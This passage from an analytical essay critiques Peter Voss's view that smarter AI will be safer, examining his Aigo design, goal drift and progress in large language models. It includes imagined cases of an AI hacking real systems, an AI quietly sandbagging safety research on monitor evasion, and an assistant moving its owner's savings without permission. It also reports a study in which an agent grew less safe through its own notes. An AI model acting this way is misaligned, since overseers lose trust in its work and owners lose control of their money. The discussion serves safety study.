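People did not consistently see a more intelligent AI as less dangerous. In one pilot study, those who read optimistic forecasts of AI's intelligence expected it to be more dangerous as well as more moral and more trustworthy.

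These studies measured what people believe about machines, so they cannot show whether Voss is wrong. But Myers and Everett also discuss evidence about the machines themselves. Among AI systems now in use, more capable models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. Voss might take this as confirmation, but Myers and Everett attribute it largely to deliberate safety training, and say that capable models without such training do not show the same agreement. If they are right, the companies' alignment work produced much of the agreement that might make such work seem unnecessary.

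### Two imagined cases

Two imagined cases help show what more intelligence would fix and what it would not. In the first, testers ask a capable AI system to break into some computers and tell it that everything is a simulation. But a set-up mistake has connected the system to the internet, and the computers are real. The system notices signs of this but discounts them and breaks in.

Voss could fairly call this another case of the Alexa problem. The system misjudged its situation and was not trying to deceive anyone. If it had properly considered the wider context, it would have recognised that its targets were real.

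But the system was skilled enough to break in, whereas Voss expects systems with poor judgement to crash before they can do any harm. More intelligence might have helped it weigh the evidence, and caring more about possible victims would have given it a reason to check before going on. The break-in alone does not show which was missing.

The other case is harder for both sides. Suppose a company asks its newest model to help with safety research, some of which involves teaching other models to evade monitoring. The model has ethical doubts about this but doesn't refuse. It does worse work than it could without saying so, and nobody notices. An older, less capable model had done its best on the same work.

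Such a case would give Voss some support. The more capable model's moral concerns would have affected its actions, so knowing and caring would be less separate in that model than in Dung's argument. Its doubts might also be reasonable, and an open refusal might have been right.

But the model did not refuse openly, although Voss predicted that honesty would come with rationality. The comparison with the older model also would not prove that greater intelligence produced the doubts, because the company might have trained the two models differently as well.

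Voss tends to treat "safer" and "more moral" as the same thing, but here the model could be more moral without being safer. Even if its objections were sound, the people relying on its work to make AI safe would not know that it was holding back.

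## Would the kind of AGI that Voss wants to build be safe?

If intelligence alone does not make a machine good, a lot depends on how its developers design and train it. Voss worked out his design in most detail with Mlađan Jovanović of Singidunum University in Belgrade. *Concepts is All You Need* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) describes a machine that learns more like a child than an LLM does. Parts of the design would make a machine easier to check and correct, but Voss also wants it to learn by itself throughout its life, which makes the checks less reliable.

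### From Rover to "animal"

When the system encounters a dog called Rover, it stores him as a vector, a list of numbers that each measure one feature, such as size. It stores actions the same way, so a ball's bouncing is recorded with numbers for speed and frequency. The system can then calculate how alike two things are, group Rover with similar animals under the concept "dog", and group dogs with other creatures under "animal". Voss thinks people differ from other animals partly because they can keep forming more abstract concepts this way, up to ideas like marriage and government.

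The concepts go into a knowledge graph, a network of things, concepts and actions joined by links that represent the relationships between them. The system consults and updates the graph with every new input, so it learns while people use it and can learn from a single example. The graph must be very fast for this to work. In a test by Voss and Jovanović, Aigo's graph completed a million searches in under half a second, while the commercial database Neo4j took over 12 minutes.

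Metacognition supervises all this, relying partly on signals that resemble emotions, such as surprise, confusion and boredom. The system also needs a carefully chosen curriculum. About half of Voss's team of 12 are what he calls "AI psychologists", who write the lessons and tests, starting at roughly the level of a three-year-old.

### The third wave

Voss often explains how this differs from an LLM using a scheme from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that divides AI into three waves. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) dates the first wave to the decades before about 2010, when engineers wrote most of the rules by hand, as they did for Deep Blue. In the second, neural networks learned statistical patterns from huge amounts of data, which led to LLMs. Third-wave systems would adapt by themselves, learn from few examples and explain their conclusions.

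Voss and Jovanović call cognitive architectures an "obvious candidate" for the third wave of AI in DARPA's scheme. But the scheme only lists what third-wave systems should do, and is no evidence that Aigo will do it. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus also deny that scaling up neural networks is enough, and favour combining them with symbolic reasoning. Their position supports hybrid systems in general, of which Aigo is one.

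LLMs use vectors too, but Voss objects that theirs reflect which words appear together, not what things are like. He told Intel that one method of turning words into vectors puts "dog" closer to "cat" than to "puppy". The example is a little unfair, because that method gives each word a single fixed vector, while an LLM adjusts the vector to the surrounding sentence. His stronger objection is that an LLM is "read-only". A conversation does not change the model itself, so new facts must go into an outside database or the context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once.

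### Four possible safeguards

A knowledge graph could make the machine's reasoning traceable. If the machine recommended a drug, an engineer could in principle follow the links that led to the recommendation. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) favours an explicit knowledge base holding an agent's goals, norms and values as well as its facts. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that engineers could then record who authorised each goal and detect tampering. They would still have to decide which values the system should have.

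All this would be an advantage over LLMs, but Voss wants to remove the parts that people can read most easily. In 2023 Aigo still relied on rules its engineers had written, and he and Jovanović planned to replace them with concepts the system could learn and change. An engineer can understand "dog" in the graph because people have that concept too, but a concept the machine forms from thousands of cases may not match any human word.

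Self-monitoring should catch many mistakes. Voss points out that a new call-centre worker knows when to fetch a supervisor, and he expects the same of an AGI. This helps when the AGI is unsure, but much less when it is confident and has the wrong goal, because it will judge its own thinking by that goal. For example, an AGI with the goal of hiding a complaint form would use self-monitoring to hide it better.

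Voss told Boom Room that his system needs only a few million words of training text, so his staff can choose good material. If a lesson turns out to be harmful, they can change it and retrain the whole system in an hour or two at most, which is far less time and money than retraining an LLM takes. They then run more than 20,000 tests to see whether it still reacts as it should.

However, the staff control the material only while they choose it, and Voss wants the machine eventually to "hit the books" largely unaided. He also told Intel that LLMs could supply much of the system's common-sense knowledge if it cross-checked their answers against one another. Different LLMs learn from much the same internet text, so they could easily agree on something false.

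Lastly, the machine would run on its owner's computer. This would protect the owner's privacy and make it harder for a company to turn the assistant against them. But the company would also find it harder to notice a fault or withdraw a dangerous version.

### When the machine changes its mind about what its goals mean

Voss and Jovanović require an AGI to be able to change or discard what it knows. But its goals are made of concepts, so the goals may change if the concepts do.

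De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives a simple example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five. Its goal gave a value to each of the old four positions, so it needs a way to value the new five.

De Blanc, who worked at the Singularity Institute, proposed translating the goal from the old positions to the new ones. Let *U* be the value the goal gives each old position, and let *φ* match each new position to the old ones. The agent can then value a new position *x* at *U*(*φ*(*x*)), averaging where *φ* divides *x* between several old positions. De Blanc used a program to search for the matching that made the predictions of the old and new models of the corridor agree best. In the best of ten runs, it matched the new right-hand end to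 the old one and split the middle position almost evenly between the two old middle positions. The agent would still go to the right-hand end, as most people would want. But de Blanc called the method ad hoc, and it needs too much computation for a large set of concepts.

Human flourishing, the value that Voss wants to train into an AGI, is much harder to translate than the end of a corridor. The meaning of even a modest rule can shift. Suppose an assistant learns not to spend its owner's money without permission. After the owner approves every grocery order for a year, the assistant concludes that permission includes any purchase the owner would obviously approve. This helps when the owner runs out of milk, but later the assistant moves the owner's savings into an investment because it is sure the owner would approve if they understood the investment.

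The assistant's concept of permission has changed, but nobody has tampered with the rule, so a log of changes to the assistant's goals would not include this change. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) calls this kind of problem goal drift and points out that it can misalign an agent even if its developers specified its values correctly.

Voss could again reply that a truly intelligent assistant would know what the rule was for, and that the graph would at least let an engineer find the revised concept. The second point is a good one, but the engineer would have to know which of many thousands of revisions to look at. Some revisions would also be improvements, since an adult-level machine should have a better idea of what is good for people than a three-year-old does.

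There is some evidence of harmful drift in LLM-based agents that learn from experience. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through three rounds of programming problems and write down strategies for later use. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with the strategies in its context. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The underlying model had not changed, and the strategies were about solving ordinary programming problems.

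In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave models records of which past actions had earned good feedback. One medical agent's records favored reassurance, so it told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. The researchers had written the records by hand, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary use. Voss could also argue that an LLM copies what worked before, whereas his system would understand why it worked. That is possible, but someone would have to test it on his system.

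Such a test would have to continue after release. Voss's 20,000 tests are useful while his staff control every version, but after release each owner's copy would learn different things. Because the system is cheap to run, every copy could repeat the tests each night, which would be impractical for a large LLM. But *Governable Individuals* (2026) points out that tests can only detect changes that affect behaviour on the tests, and that good conduct is evidence of how an agent has behaved so far. It recommends placing limits on an agent's authority outside the part that learns. For example, a bank could refuse any transfer above a certain sum unless the owner confirmed it in person, however the assistant had come to interpret "permission".

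Banning further learning would not solve the problem either. *Position* (2026) argues that fixed systems become unsafe as the world changes, or need people to step in, which brings its own risks. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes a compromise for LLMs, in which developers train a model to meet people's current preferences but penalise it for departing from behaviour they approved earlier. Old safeguards fade if the penalty is too small, but the model also keeps its old mistakes if the penalty is too large. Voss's system learns by different methods, but it would face the same trade-off.

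### What Aigo has shown

Voss and Jovanović tested an earlier version of Aigo in late August 2023. They gave it 419 simple statements, some of which corrected others. For example, one said that Tina wanted a dog and a cat, and the next said that she only wanted a cat. They then asked 737 questions. Aigo scored 88.89%, Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 35.33% and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored under 1%.

GPT-4's limited context length probably explains much of its failure. The version tested could take in 8,000 tokens, or pieces of words, at a time. At about ten tokens a sentence, the statements would have fitted, but not together with all the questions and answers. Claude 2 could take in 100,000 tokens, which should have been enough for the entire test, so its low score is better evidence for Voss.

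But Voss and Jovanović designed the test, and it suited a system built to store facts as they arrive. They also marked the answers, by "a reasonable human standard". Neither Aigo's score nor Claude's corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 737, so they may have given partial credit or averaged several runs. In the same paper, they recommend that outsiders design such tests, so that the tests measure what a system should be able to do rather than what it already can.

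The 2023 version of Aigo also differed from their design, since it had hand-written rules and no longer had the built-in vector support that the design depends on. The test measured recall of new facts, not safety, and both rival models are now long out of date.

Voss has since removed the hand-written rules. Around the start of 2026, he reported in *The Secret is Out* that the new system had reached roughly the language and reasoning ability of a three- or four-year-old after less than ten person-years of work, and that his team was aiming for the level of a five-year-old. He mentioned his own benchmarks and standard cognitive tests but gave no scores. In February 2026, the notice for his talk at FUTO's *Beyond LLMs* (2026) still described Aigo as "now being upgraded" to human-level intelligence. Even an excellent safety record at this stage would be weak evidence about the safety of an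 adult-level machine.

### If LLMs get there first

Voss told Boom Room that LLMs can "never" learn incrementally. He had co-authored a review of more than 200 papers on attempts to make them do so. He blames their training method, which usually adjusts the whole network, so new learning can overwrite old learning, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. He agrees with the AI researcher Yann LeCun that LLMs are a dead end on the way to AGI.

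LLM-based systems have nevertheless improved very quickly. ARC-AGI-3 tests them on unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

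These results count against the idea that LLMs can only repeat what they have seen. But they do not quite meet Voss's test for AGI, that a machine can learn a new job as easily as a person can. A model could solve a puzzle or finish a project and remember nothing of it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that LLMs still lack continual learning and that many researchers see this as a big roadblock.

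But "never" is probably too strong. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents language models that update their own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In the online discussion *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, one commenter pointed to a method for instant updates that Sakana AI released in February 2026. Voss told Intel that he would reconsider if somebody could train a system in bulk and then update it in real time. These methods aim to do that, though they may not be good enough yet.

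The same commenter argued that a system is learning if it can acquire new knowledge and skills by any means. Voss does not count notes in an outside database as learning, because they leave the model unchanged. This distinction matters less for safety than he thinks, since Shao's coding agent became less safe through notes alone. LLMs that learn to update themselves could also become less safe. According to *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), further training does not necessarily preserve a model's alignment.

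Voss's opinion of LLMs should make him more worried about AI risk. He says that they learn from garbage, cannot explain themselves and do not apply human values consistently. If LLMs have these flaws but become more capable than he thinks they can, the first AGI will have none of the safeguards in his design. His assurances about cognitive AI would not apply to it, and it could do a lot of harm without meeting his definition of AGI.

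### An assistant for everyone

Voss is most excited about giving everyone in the world a personal assistant, much like the adviser he hoped for in his 2005 lecture. He compares it to a little angel on your shoulder and to an extra layer of the brain. You would own it and decide what it shared with others. He told Intel that his current systems run on a five-year-old laptop and that a full assistant should eventually fit on a phone. He does expect companies to charge more for demanding uses such as research.

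He also expects the assistant to help people cope with abundance, which he likens to everybody winning the lottery. It could act as a psychologist for those whose identity depends on their work. The idea is attractive, but people who lose their jobs would still need money for rent, even if goods were cheap. Voss admits he has not found an income scheme he really likes.

A serious argument for wide ownership is that it would stop a few companies or governments from keeping all the power of AGI for themselves. But Nielsen (2024) observes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that a deeper understanding of the world gives people more power to damage it as well as to improve it. The biology that Voss's AI cancer researchers would master could also help somebody design a pathogen. If a billion people had such an assistant and one in a million of them wanted to kill on a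 large scale, a thousand would-be killers would have expert help.

Voss would presumably answer that the assistant's values would make it refuse. But he also promises that it will serve its owner's agenda, and it cannot do both if the owner wants to commit murder. Even if he puts human flourishing first, the owner would still have the machine at home and could corrupt it using the same features that make it easy for Voss's staff to correct. Anyone who got hold of the training tools could rewrite the lessons and retrain it on one computer in an afternoon.

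Voss says he will release the technology publicly only once his team has fully validated that it is safe and reliable. The team could not take back a program that was running on a billion private phones, so they would have to get the validation right the first time.
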